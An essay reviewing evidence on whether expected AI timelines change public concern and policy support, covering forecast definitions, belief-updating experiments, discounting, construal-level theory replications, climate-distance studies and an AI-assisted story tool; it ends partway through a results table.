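# How expected AI timelines affect concern about AI risk and support for acting on it

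## What a timeline is and why its date could change concern

An AI timeline is a belief about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters, researchers and company heads publish timelines, sometimes as a single year and sometimes as probabilities spread over many years. Advanced AI may do serious harm, up to human extinction, and people who worry about that harm have long wondered how to make others take it seriously. Many of them suppose that the public, governments and companies are unconcerned because they think powerful AI is far off, and that they will become concerned once they believe it is close.

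*Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that most people who say they don't believe in catastrophic risk from AGI don't expect AGI soon enough to bother thinking about it now. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) If events visibly proved these people wrong, public opinion could change massively. The precedent is COVID-19, when attitudes changed within weeks, partly because a few alarmed people urged everyone they knew to look at the evidence.

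The post describes itself as a quick sketch and isn't based on a survey. Its COVID precedent doesn't quite fit a forecast, because people could watch COVID arrive, whereas a forecast gives them only a number. The post also suggests that people are indifferent because they never really picture a superhuman agent, and a date does little to change that. A commenter expects the public to become louder and more divided, with between 10% and 50% of people wanting to ban AI at any cost and the two American parties taking opposite sides. A reply draws a discouraging parallel with climate change, where public belief fell while the evidence was mounting.

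Campaigners disagree about whether dates help, and neither of the two arguments below includes a measurement. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that lobbies to halt development of the most advanced models, complains in *Enough about AI timelines* that timeline talk can scare newcomers without helping them to act. One commenter disagrees, saying that empirical forecasting has already got people, including some in government, to pay attention to AGI when they would otherwise be busy with other problems.

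### What the terms mean

A timeline is best expressed as a probability distribution over years, as the philosopher Toby Ord does in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His median, the year by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Short timelines put most of the probability within about ten years, and long timelines put most of it well beyond that. These labels have changed meaning. Ord repeats an observation by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 and thought it premature to work on controlling it. Today many people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

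A date also needs a defined event, and definitions of AGI vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Other definitions measure output on tasks, the ability to replace workers, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI against five such families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under one family and failed under three, and the evidence could not settle it under the economic family. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another judge might score some families differently, but it would be hard to reach the same result for all five.

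The wording of the question can move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Those answers predate the progress of the past two years and are a poor guide to what researchers expect now, but they show that "when will AI arrive?" is too vague to answer without defining what counts as arrival. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers planning their route from the valley find the idea of being inside the cloud useful, and they argue about whether they are in it only when the mist starts to thicken. In early 2026 he thought it was already debatable whether AI had reached that point.

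Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* gives the definition used by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered this definition took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. The definition refers to a change that would affect human well-being and power more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Ord's 2038 date is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A survey respondent who reads "transformative AI by 2030" may have neither definition in mind.

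Hearing such a date can change a person's concern, priorities or policy support, which surveys measure with different questions. Concern is how worried someone says they are, priority is how high a person or an institution ranks a risk against other problems, and policy support is agreement with a specific measure, such as safety standards or a slowdown. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) asked 4,890 US adults how much they worry about AI in their daily lives, and 60% answered "not at all" or "only a little bit". The same people tended to agree more with statements about serious danger from AI than with the idea of speeding it up, so people can evidently think AI is dangerous without worrying about it much day to day.

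To find out whether a date changes any of these, researchers run survey experiments, in which they show randomly chosen groups different information and compare the answers. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), for instance, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned Americans different dates for job losses from transformative AI. Random assignment matters because an ordinary survey cannot show whether the expectation or the worry came first. Expecting AI soon may make people worry more, or worrying about AI may make them expect it sooner, which is reverse causation.

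### From a forecast to an institution's decision

For a forecast of an early date to produce action through public alarm, five things must happen in order. The forecast must change the date people expect. That expectation must make AI feel near, and that feeling must raise their concern. Their concern must then turn into support for some measure, and that support must lead an institution to act. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

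Start with belief. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, review studies in which economists gave people a fact or a forecast and measured how far they moved towards it. The usual summary is a learning rate, the weight *w* in

new belief = old belief + *w* × (forecast − old belief).

A person with *w* = 1 adopts the forecast outright, and one with *w* = 0 ignores it. For forecasts from professionals, the studies found rates of 0.39 for inflation and 0.32 for the chance of a recession. Two weeks later, the recession rate had dropped to 0.13. If the two recession rates also applied to AI, a person who expected AGI in 2060 and read a forecast of 2030 would say about 2050 straight afterwards and about 2056 two weeks later. People may well respond differently to AI forecasts than to inflation forecasts, since few have a settled view of the date to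 begin with, but we still can't assume that people who are told 2030 believe it.

A person can also believe that AGI will arrive soon without feeling that it is near. Someone may think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 and still keep paying into the same pension. Psychologists use the term psychological distance for how far away something feels, which depends on time, space, social distance and likelihood. An event two years away may therefore still feel remote if it seems unlikely or seems to be happening to other people far away.

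Whether a nearer date raises concern depends on what the person thinks is coming. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting under many of the assumptions he tries. Someone convinced by this argument has reason to be pleased on learning that superintelligence is five years away, as does anyone who thinks the danger is close to zero.

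Concerned people may still not back a policy because they doubt that it would reduce the risk (they lack what researchers call an efficacy belief) or because they dislike its cost. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues review, accurate figures on the income distribution made Americans 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had grown, but left their policy preferences largely unchanged. By contrast, evidence that low-skilled immigration does no harm to the labor market made people more optimistic about its effects by 0.17 standard deviations and more favorable to such immigration by 0.14. Across the review, though, attitudes generally move much less than beliefs.

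Public support is one of several pressures on an institution. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that public alarm in the US slows American companies, narrows their lead over China and so pushes everyone to cut corners on safety. A government that fears this could speed up AI development even if it shares the public's alarm. Officials also read forecasts, so a government could act without public pressure.

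The losses multiply across the five steps, so if each step passed on half of the change before it, about 3% of the original shift would reach the end. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured all five steps in one study, but it shows how a forecast can change beliefs without visibly affecting law.

### How much a date should matter to a calm planner

Before blaming people for failing to react, it helps to know how strongly they ought to react. Take two planners who agree about everything except the date. One has a median arrival of 5 years from now, the other of 35. Both think that AI will come eventually, and that when it does there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. (The figure is close to one that Ord gave in his book *The Precipice* for existential catastrophe from AI this century.)

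Suppose first that arrival has the same chance of happening in every year that it has not happened yet. A median of 5 years then means a yearly chance of about 13%, and a median of 35 years means about 2%. With median *m*, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

Over ten years this comes to 75% for the first planner and 18% for the second. Multiplying by the 10% chance of catastrophe gives a risk over the next decade of 7.5% for the first and 1.8% for the second, a bit more than four to one. The gap narrows over longer periods. Over fifty years the risks are 10% and 6.3%, and over a long enough period both planners face the same 10%.

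The date could also matter because of discounting, which gives later costs and benefits less weight. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on the discount rate governments should use for long-term public projects. The median answer was 2% a year, and over three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. If AI arrives in 5 years and causes harm then, the harm keeps 91% of its weight at a 2% rate. The same harm in 35 years keeps 50%, so the earlier one counts about 1.8 times as much.

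The choice of rate changes this less than one might fear. The UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) breaks down the 3.5% then in use for British public spending:

0.5% (pure impatience) + 1 × 2% (expected growth in consumption) + 1% (allowance for catastrophic risk) = 3.5%.

At that rate the ratio rises to about 2.8, before the adjustments that the government makes for projects of more than thirty years. But the growth term exists because an extra pound means less to richer people, and it's hard to see why a death should matter less because the victim would have been rich. The catastrophe allowance is also awkward to apply when studying catastrophe itself. With only the 0.5% for impatience, the nearer harm weighs 1.16 times as much as the later one. Discounting therefore gives only a small reason to care more about the early date.

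The largest difference is in the time left to prepare, which is seven times as long for the second planner.

| Quantity | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 35 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over the next ten years | 7.5% | 1.8% | 4.2 |
| Weight of the harm at a 2% discount rate | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Years left to prepare | 5 | 35 | 1 to 7 |
| Total risk, whenever AI arrives | 10% | 10% | 1 |

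The last row stays level because catastrophe from the arrival of advanced AI is mostly a step risk, meaning a risk that comes with a transition. Waiting longer for the transition does not by itself raise or lower the risk. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. The forum encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction.

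The two planners arguably should not both say 10%, since thirty more years of safety research ought to make the arrival safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) roughly estimates a 50% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, falling by about one percentage point with each year of research. Arrival after 5 years would then carry a 45% risk, and arrival after 35 years a 15% risk. The paper presents these numbers as guesses, and a long wait has dangers of its own, above all from other new technologies such as synthetic biology. Still, anyone who thinks preparation works has a good reason to find the early date more dangerous overall. But that reason depends on their view of preparation. Someone who thinks the safety problem is easy, or that researchers will make headway only in the last few years before arrival, whenever that is, can learn the new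 date and still say 10%.

A change in timeline should change how urgent the work seems to nearly everyone. A program that needs ten years to produce results has an 82% chance of finishing before AI arrives under the long timeline and a 25% chance under the short one. A planner who moves from the long timeline to the short one should therefore bring work forward and may need to choose different work, though which work suits which date is disputed. If asked "How worried are you that AI will one day cause a catastrophe?", the same planner can give the same answer as before without being mistaken. If asked about the next ten years, they should give a risk about four times as high. When a survey question names no period, respondents can answer about the next ten years or about any time in the future, so finding that concern stays the same is not enough to show that people ignored the date.

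## Whether distance in time makes people think more abstractly

Unlike the two planners, most people don't calculate their risks, and psychologists have proposed a reason why a distant danger may not worry them even when they accept its date and probability. Construal-level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman have developed since the late 1990s, holds that people think about near events in concrete detail and about distant ones in terms of a few general features. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that someone who expects a dangerous system in 35 years has only a vague idea of it. If vague dangers don't worry people, a nearer date might make this one concrete enough to worry them.

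A construal is the way a person represents something in thought. Trope and Liberman (2003), in *Temporal Construal*, call a construal high-level when it keeps only the features that give an event its meaning, and low-level when it also includes context and incidental details. A high-level construal of an action describes why someone does it, and a low-level one describes how. Researchers might think of a study planned for next year as "advancing science", and once it is under way, as "entering the data collected this morning".

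Trope and Liberman suspect that picturing distant events in outline begins as a sensible habit, because details usually become available only as an event approaches, and people can often put off thinking about them until then. They suspect that people then overextend the habit, doing the same even when they know as much about a distant event as about a near one. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, add that general ideas are more likely to still apply in distant situations. Asking someone to "play a CD" works only where people own CDs, whereas "play some music" works almost anywhere.

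In their later review, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), Trope and Liberman define four kinds of psychological distance (time, space, social distance and likelihood), each measured from the self in the here and now. They predict that greater distance of any kind makes people think more abstractly.

### Robin Hanson's near and far thinking

On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson expanded the theory into a general account of how people think about the future. *Near-Far Summary* proposes that near things bring other near things to mind, and likewise for far things. LessWrong's *near far thinking* lists here, now, us, concrete details and safe, feasible acts as near, and strangers, unlikely global events, symbolic concerns, confident predictions and polarized judgments as far. If this is right, a person who thinks AI is decades away will also tend to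 see it as improbable and as somebody else's problem, even without evidence for either.

Part of this comes from Trope and Liberman's 2010 review, which reports that thinking of an event as distant in one way leads people to think of it as distant in others. Hanson also argues that far thinking is more idealistic, and that "far minds are also more deluded and hypocritical". On that view, people with long timelines could hold high ideals about humanity's future with AI but do nothing to act on them. This may well describe some people, but Hanson's post offers no experiment on hypocrisy. His scheme also relies on the claim that distance makes thinking more abstract, which psychologists have now tested many times.

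### From 32 participants to a meta-analysis

The usual test is the Behavioral Identification Form, a list of 25 everyday actions that the psychologists Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. For each action, people choose which of two descriptions they prefer, one concrete and one abstract. Locking a door, for example, is either "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house", and taking a test is either "answering questions" or "showing one's knowledge". The score is the number of times a person picks the abstract description.

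In 1998 Liberman and Trope gave 19 of the items to 32 people, asking some to imagine doing these things tomorrow and others to imagine doing them next year. The next-year group chose more of the abstract descriptions. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026), which reports a far larger repeat of the study, puts the original difference at d = 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.66), where d is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. That is about twice the average effect in social psychology, which Soderberg and colleagues give as 0.43. But with 16 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly d = 0.72 to be statistically significant, so a study this small can find only a large effect or no significant effect.

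Liberman, Sagristano and Trope (2002), in *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*, found further support using other measures. Participants sorted objects into broader categories when the objects belonged to a situation in the distant future. They also expected distant experiences to be more typical of their kind, with good ones better and bad ones worse.

In the first large test with the form, in 2009, Bar-Anan collected answers from 897 people on 13 of the items. Those imagining the more distant time chose slightly fewer abstract descriptions, the opposite of what the theory predicts (d = −0.18, with an interval that excludes zero). The data remained unpublished, but *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 2021) lists them beside seven smaller comparisons, six of which favored the theory.

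Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of all four distances and found an average effect of 0.475, or 0.49 for time alone. Such averages are too high when studies with unfavorable results go unpublished. To correct for this, the team used a statistical method to estimate the number of missing studies, which added 39 and cut the overall effect to 0.299. They still preferred their original figure, reasoning that imprecise measures make effects look smaller and so partly cancel the bias. However, Calderon and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by Maier and colleagues, which used newer methods to correct for bias and put the effect close to zero.

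Sánchez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 485 students at the University of California, Davis, after publicly registering their analysis plan. To make the date feel real, they had each student select the date one day or one year ahead and then spend a minute imagining life at that point. The one-year group chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 in the one-day group (d = 0.276, interval 0.097 to 0.455). The share choosing "securing the house" was 65% in the one-day group and 70% in the one-year group. For growing a garden, the share choosing "getting fresh vegetables" over "planting seeds" was also higher in the one-year group, at 50% compared with 35%. But for picking an apple, the share choosing the abstract answer, "getting something to eat", was lower in the one-year group, at 69% compared with 78%. Sánchez and colleagues warn that the results for single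 items are noisy. The overall result is decent evidence for a real but modest effect among attentive American students.

### The replication in 27 countries and regions

Calderon and colleagues then organized 78 laboratories to test all four distances on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Their study is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. In choosing which experiments to repeat, they excluded any that others had already failed to replicate and any whose original results were not significant, which if anything favored the theory. They also tested five measures of abstraction by telling people to think abstractly or concretely. Only scores on the Behavioral Identification Form changed as expected, and the effect was large (d = 1.42).

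They closely repeated the original experiments on time and space, using materials from the original researchers. There were no suitable original experiments on social distance and likelihood, so they adapted the same design for those.

| Distance | Near version | Far version | People | Original d | New d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow | Doing them next year | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
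| Space | New home just outside one's own city | New home near a distant city | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A similar person does them | A dissimilar person does them | 2,926 | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance of helping a friend move | 5% chance | 2,936 | – | 0.03 |

Time was the only distance with an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and only barely, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.16. People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, about a third of a description more than the 9.09 chosen by people who imagined tomorrow.

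It helps to translate d into how far the two groups overlap. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the shared area is

overlap = 2Φ(−|*d*|/2),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For d = 0.08 the overlap is about 97%. Put another way, if you picked one person at random from each group, the person imagining next year would have the more abstract score about 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. In the 1998 study the same figure would have been 74%.

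| Test of distance in time | People | d | Overlap of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and Trope, 1998 | 32 | 0.92 | 65% |
| Bar-Anan, 2009 | 897 | −0.18 | 93% |
| Sánchez and colleagues | 485 | 0.28 | 89% |
| Calderon and colleagues | 2,941 | 0.08 | 97% |

The last two results conflict less than they appear to, because a true effect between about 0.10 and 0.16 would fall within both confidence intervals. The typical earlier experiment, with 70 people, was far too small to detect such an effect reliably. Calderon and colleagues calculate that an experiment needs 4,927 people to have an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.08.

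People described an event in almost the same terms whether it was a day or a year away, even though the later date felt further off. When Calderon and colleagues asked people from the other three experiments how distant "tomorrow" or "next year" felt, the answers differed by almost a full standard deviation (d = 0.98). Laboratories where the gap felt larger did not find larger effects on abstraction. Inattention doesn't explain the weak result. About a fifth of the people in the time experiment couldn't correctly say afterwards which date they had been asked to imagine, but removing them left d at 0.08, although the interval then just included zero.

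The negative result for social distance came from a flaw in the form. A reviewer pointed out that the abstract descriptions tend to be nicer ("showing friendliness" sounds better than "saying hello"), and when Calderon and colleagues had people rate the pairs, they found the abstract options clearly more pleasant (d = 0.75). In the social experiment, participants read about either someone much like themselves or someone of another age and gender with whom they had little in common. They gave the similar person the more flattering descriptions, which tended to be the abstract ones. When the researchers adjusted for pleasantness, the effect shrank to 0.006. The same adjustment raised the effect of time only slightly, to 0.12.

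*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports repeating 20 published studies drawn at random from the literature on the theory as a whole. With samples two and a half times as large as the originals, 19 of the 20 failed to replicate.

### How defenders of the theory have replied

A commentary on the multi-lab study, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, accepts that the replication failed but argues that considerable other evidence supports the effect, including recent large studies with registered plans. It also restates the reason for expecting the effect, which is that a thing's general features change less over distance than its specific ones do. This is a good argument that thinking abstractly about distant events would be useful, but it doesn't establish that people do it. Sánchez and colleagues' result, probably the best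 of the favorable evidence on time, is less than a third the size of the 1998 effect.

A better defense is that the test is narrow. The form covers only the difference between why and how. The theory also covers the differences between causes and effects and between broad and narrow categories, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to these. They also mention a modified version of the form that may give larger and more reliable effects of time. People's engagement could matter too. Soderberg and colleagues found larger effects in studies that asked people to imagine a distance than in studies that presented it as real, and suggested that imagining takes more mental effort. Sánchez and colleagues had people spend a minute imagining, which would fit that explanation, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

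Defenders of the theory have had to explain mixed results before. After Žeželj and Jokić tried to replicate findings on moral judgment and got inconsistent results, Eyal, Liberman and Trope offered an explanation based on the theory in *Thinking of Why a Transgression Occurred May Draw Attention to Extenuating Circumstances*. As their title suggests, asking why someone did wrong can bring excuses to mind. This is plausible, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because thinking about the "why" could make people either harsher or more lenient. Calderon and colleagues reasonably ask proponents of such a broad theory to specify when its effects reliably appear. Until they do, we shouldn't assume that a later AI date makes people think noticeably more abstractly about AI.

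### Five years against thirty-five

Comparing events a day away with events a year away is a poor substitute for comparing short and long AI timelines, because 5 years and 35 years are both well beyond the "distant" date in nearly all of these experiments. If people only sort events into near and far, both arrival dates count as far, and switching between them wouldn't change how abstractly people think. If abstraction keeps increasing with time, a thirty-year gap might have a much larger effect than a one-year gap.

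Soderberg and colleagues compared studies that used different dates to find the shape of this relationship. Effects were larger when the gap between the two dates was larger, and also when the nearer date was itself further off, which would suggest that abstraction rises faster as events recede. But the second pattern depended heavily on three studies, and research on how people value delayed rewards suggests the opposite, that people are less sensitive to differences between dates the further off both dates are. The analysis also covered only gaps of up to a year, because just a handful of studies had used gaps of close to ten years. The fitted line rises by about 0.001 standard deviations per day, so extending it to a gap of thirty years would give an absurd difference of about 11 standard deviations. The experiments therefore can't settle how a thirty-year change in an AI timeline would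 affect how abstractly people think.

### From abstraction to worry

The experiments with the form tested whether distance in time changes how people describe actions such as brushing their teeth or paying the rent. None of them measured concern, and a person could describe AI in the same terms at a near date and a distant one while worrying about it much more at one of those dates.

Even if distance made people think much more abstractly, they wouldn't necessarily worry less. In Trope and Liberman's account, distance gives more weight to the value of the abstract description, whether that value is good or bad. Helping should seem more attractive from further away, because "helping another person" sounds better than handing a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night, while peeking at a neighbor's exam should seem worse when people think of it as "cheating". For AI,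 "humanity loses control of its future" may well sound worse than any of the particular faults and accidents that would lead to it, so a person who thinks in those general terms could find the distant danger more alarming. The popular argument that a far date makes the danger vague, and that people are therefore indifferent to it, assumes that vague dangers frighten people less. That assumption isn't part of construal-level theory.

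In a second analysis, Soderberg and colleagues looked at how distance affects evaluations, predictions and behavior. Across 179 studies the average effect was 0.526, or 0.383 after the same correction for missing studies. Calderon and colleagues find this puzzling. If distance hardly changes abstraction, it's hard to see how abstraction could produce effects that large on these other outcomes. One possibility is that publication bias inflated these effects too, which the audit's nineteen failures make easy to believe. Another is that distance affects judgment through something other than abstraction.

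Distance in time could plausibly affect concern through emotion. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, which examines how people feel about future suffering, starts from research suggesting that people favor the present partly because they can imagine nearer events more vividly, and extends the idea to harm that will befall others. A choice between "securing the house" and "putting a key in the lock" is a poor measure of how vividly someone can picture a disaster, or how much the picture upsets them. Distance could therefore weaken concern even if it doesn't change scores on the form. Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory when they gave Americans different dates for AI job losses, but their findings about worry and policy don't depend on the theory being right. The same is true of findings from climate studies that varied how near a danger felt and then asked people how concerned they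 were.

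## Whether making a risk feel near raises concern and support for action

Researchers have tested whether making a risk feel near raises concern and support for action most often on climate change. Experts describe climate change, like advanced AI, with dates and probabilities, and campaigners have long argued that people neglect it because its harms seem to lie in the future and fall on others. The studies measure how near the risk feels, how concerned people are, and what they would support or do, such as backing a carbon tax or giving up money or time.

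### What surveys show

Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, used interviews that the polling company Ipsos MORI conducted with 1,822 people in Great Britain in early 2010. Interviewers asked people when Britain would start feeling the effects of climate change, whether it would affect their local area and people like them, how certain it was, and how concerned they felt. People who saw climate change as closer were more concerned. Six measures of distance together explained 54% of the variation in concern.

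Timing was less strongly related to concern than some of the other measures. Among people who gave similar answers on everything else, those who expected the effects of climate change one standard deviation later were 0.12 standard deviations less concerned. The corresponding differences were 0.30 for whether people like them would suffer and 0.35 for uncertainty. The figure for uncertainty is probably too high, because that scale includes the statement that the seriousness of climate change is exaggerated, and agreeing with that is close to saying you aren't very concerned.

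The interviewers also asked whether people were prepared to greatly reduce their energy use. Those who expected the effects sooner were slightly more willing, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Spence and colleagues accounted for concern. This is consistent with nearness raising concern, which in turn raises willingness to act, but reverse causation could produce the same pattern, and Spence and colleagues warn that a survey taken once can't identify the cause. They add that people who expect large effects may, for that reason alone, expect to be among those affected. People who saw climate change as distant in another sense, because they thought it would mostly affect developing countries, were no more concerned than others but slightly more prepared to cut their energy use.

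The survey gives little support to the idea that most people think of climate change as far off. When asked about timing, 41% said Britain was already feeling the effects, which was the most common answer, and very few said the effects were more than 50 years away or would never come. According to Grist, other writers often cite the paper for the opposite conclusion. Grist also mentions a 1997 Gallup poll in which 48% of people said global warming was already happening.

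*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed polls like these and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. If so, a campaign to make it feel nearer mostly tells people what they already believe. The review also found that people who see climate change as distant don't reliably do less about it. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reported that nine of 26 studies found the expected link, and that 25 of 30 experiments that tried to reduce the distance failed to increase action. Counting studies this way is a bit unfair to the theory, because a small experiment will usually miss a small effect and be counted as a failure. It is better to look at how large the effects were.

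### Experiments that changed the distance

Jones, Hine and Marks (2017), in *The Future is Now*, randomly assigned 333 Australians to read a message that presented climate change as either near or distant, then measured felt distance, concern and intentions to reduce emissions. The near version led to more concern and stronger intentions. Two kinds of felt distance explained the effect: how uncertain the harm seemed and whether it would affect people like the reader. Felt distance in time did not explain any of it.

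A message about local floods next year and one about faraway droughts in 2080 differ in the harm they describe as well as its distance, and the nearer harm may be worse. *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (2018) makes this criticism of earlier experiments and tries to hold the harm constant. Americans did a visual task that made the Maldives, an island nation that faces severe damage from climate change, look either close or far away. People shown the islands as close judged them to be nearer and described their problems in more concrete language, as construal-level theory predicts (though the theory has a poor replication record). They did not support climate policy any more than the others did.

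A conjoint experiment can also separate the kinds of distance, because researchers vary each feature of a description independently and at random. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* used this method to show 700 Republicans descriptions of natural disasters. Their attitudes became more favorable to climate action when the disaster was more severe or hit their own social group. Highlighting harm to their own group had an effect of about 2 to 5 percentage points. How soon the disaster would happen, how likely it was, and where it would happen generally made no significant difference.

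The evidence on time alone is a little more encouraging when researchers combine many experiments. Huang and Xu (2022), in *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception, Attitude, Behavioral Intention, and Behavior*, averaged studies in which a message stressed either the near or the distant consequences of a behavior, including smoking, drinking and diet. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, separately averaged surveys and experiments on climate change. Both teams report correlations, which can be converted to the effect size d with

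*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²).

| Evidence | Outcome | People | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate surveys (Langlais and colleagues) | Climate action, among those who feel further away | 36,305 | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Climate experiments (Langlais and colleagues) | Climate action, after a message that reduces distance | 57,855 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Near against distant consequences (Huang and Xu) | Perceived risk | 977 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
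| Near against distant consequences (Huang and Xu) | Intentions | 5,888 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Huang and Xu found no effect on attitudes or actual behavior. A near time frame seems to make a risk look somewhat larger but to have less effect on outcomes closer to real action. The effects were stronger when messages named specific points in time, which is relevant to forecasts that give a year.

The survey and experimental results on climate differ greatly. If feeling distant caused most of the inaction seen in surveys, reducing the distance should have increased action by much more than 0.06 standard deviations. The climate messages may have had little effect because people already saw climate change as near. Langlais and colleagues found slight evidence against this explanation, since neither the year of a study nor the participants' vulnerability to climate change explained why results differed.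 They found larger effects when messages reduced several kinds of distance at once, and suggest that under good conditions the effect on personal intentions could exceed a correlation of 0.10.

The messages may also have failed to make climate change feel nearer. According to the title of Seger, Burkardt and colleagues' *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* (2026), felt distance "inconsistently responds" to messages that bring the subject closer socially or in time. The wording seems to matter. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* reports that a threat feels more immediate and motivates more action when people hear how much time is left rather than a date. "Nine years from now" would then work better than "in 2035" for the same forecast.

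### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

The largest experiment compared a text meant to make climate change feel closer with ten other ways of persuading people. For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked behavioral scientists to propose interventions that took no more than five minutes on average, and chose eleven. They then randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

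The distance text described how climate change was already affecting every region, and covered two recent disasters near the participant. Americans, for example, read about the 2021 heat wave and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Participants then picked from a list the parts of their lives that climate change affects, learned that the correct answer was all of them, and wrote a few sentences about what it would do to their family and community, imagining the effects happening today.

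Afterwards everyone rated their belief in climate change (including whether it is a serious threat to humanity), rated nine policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task that involved searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

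| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect of the distance text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (0–100) | The distance text, +2.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Policy support (0–100) | Writing a letter to a future generation, +2.6 points | Increased, but by less than the letter |
| Willingness to share | Frightening facts about climate change, +12.1% | Increased |
| Trees planted | None did better than the control text | Decreased |

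The distance text thus ranked first of eleven interventions on belief but was among those that made people plant fewer trees. This may be partly because participants ran out of patience, since the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the distance text was not one of them. They also raise the possibility that vivid accounts of damage made planting a few trees feel pointless.

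Within every group, people who supported climate policy more also planted more trees. Despite this correlation, a text that increased support did not necessarily increase planting. In a linked study, neither academics nor members of the public predicted the effects on planting more accurately than simple rules such as "nothing will work".

The distance text could increase belief even among skeptics (people with initial belief below 35 on the scale). But it did little to raise their support for policy, which rose mainly among people with moderate to high initial belief. Average belief was already about 86, so most participants had little room to increase. Vlasceanu and colleagues report that the best interventions had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and similar countries. None of the four outcomes measured how near climate change felt, so we can't know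 from this experiment how much closer the text made it feel.

### The As-If Machine

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how near a possible future felt to people and found a way to make it feel much nearer. They built a program that helps people write a story about their own life in that future. The person fills in a form about their circumstances. A language model uses the answers to write an opening scene, predict how the event would affect that person, and combine the two into a plot. The person continues the story in their own words, and when they pause, the program suggests how to continue the sentence. Participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions across the two experiments. They wrote about the feelings themselves and used the program mostly for physical detail.

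Ashkinaze and colleagues registered their plans for both experiments in advance. The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. One group spent six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. A third group used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colors. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its expert-written story came from a NATO workshop.

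| Effect of the program, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
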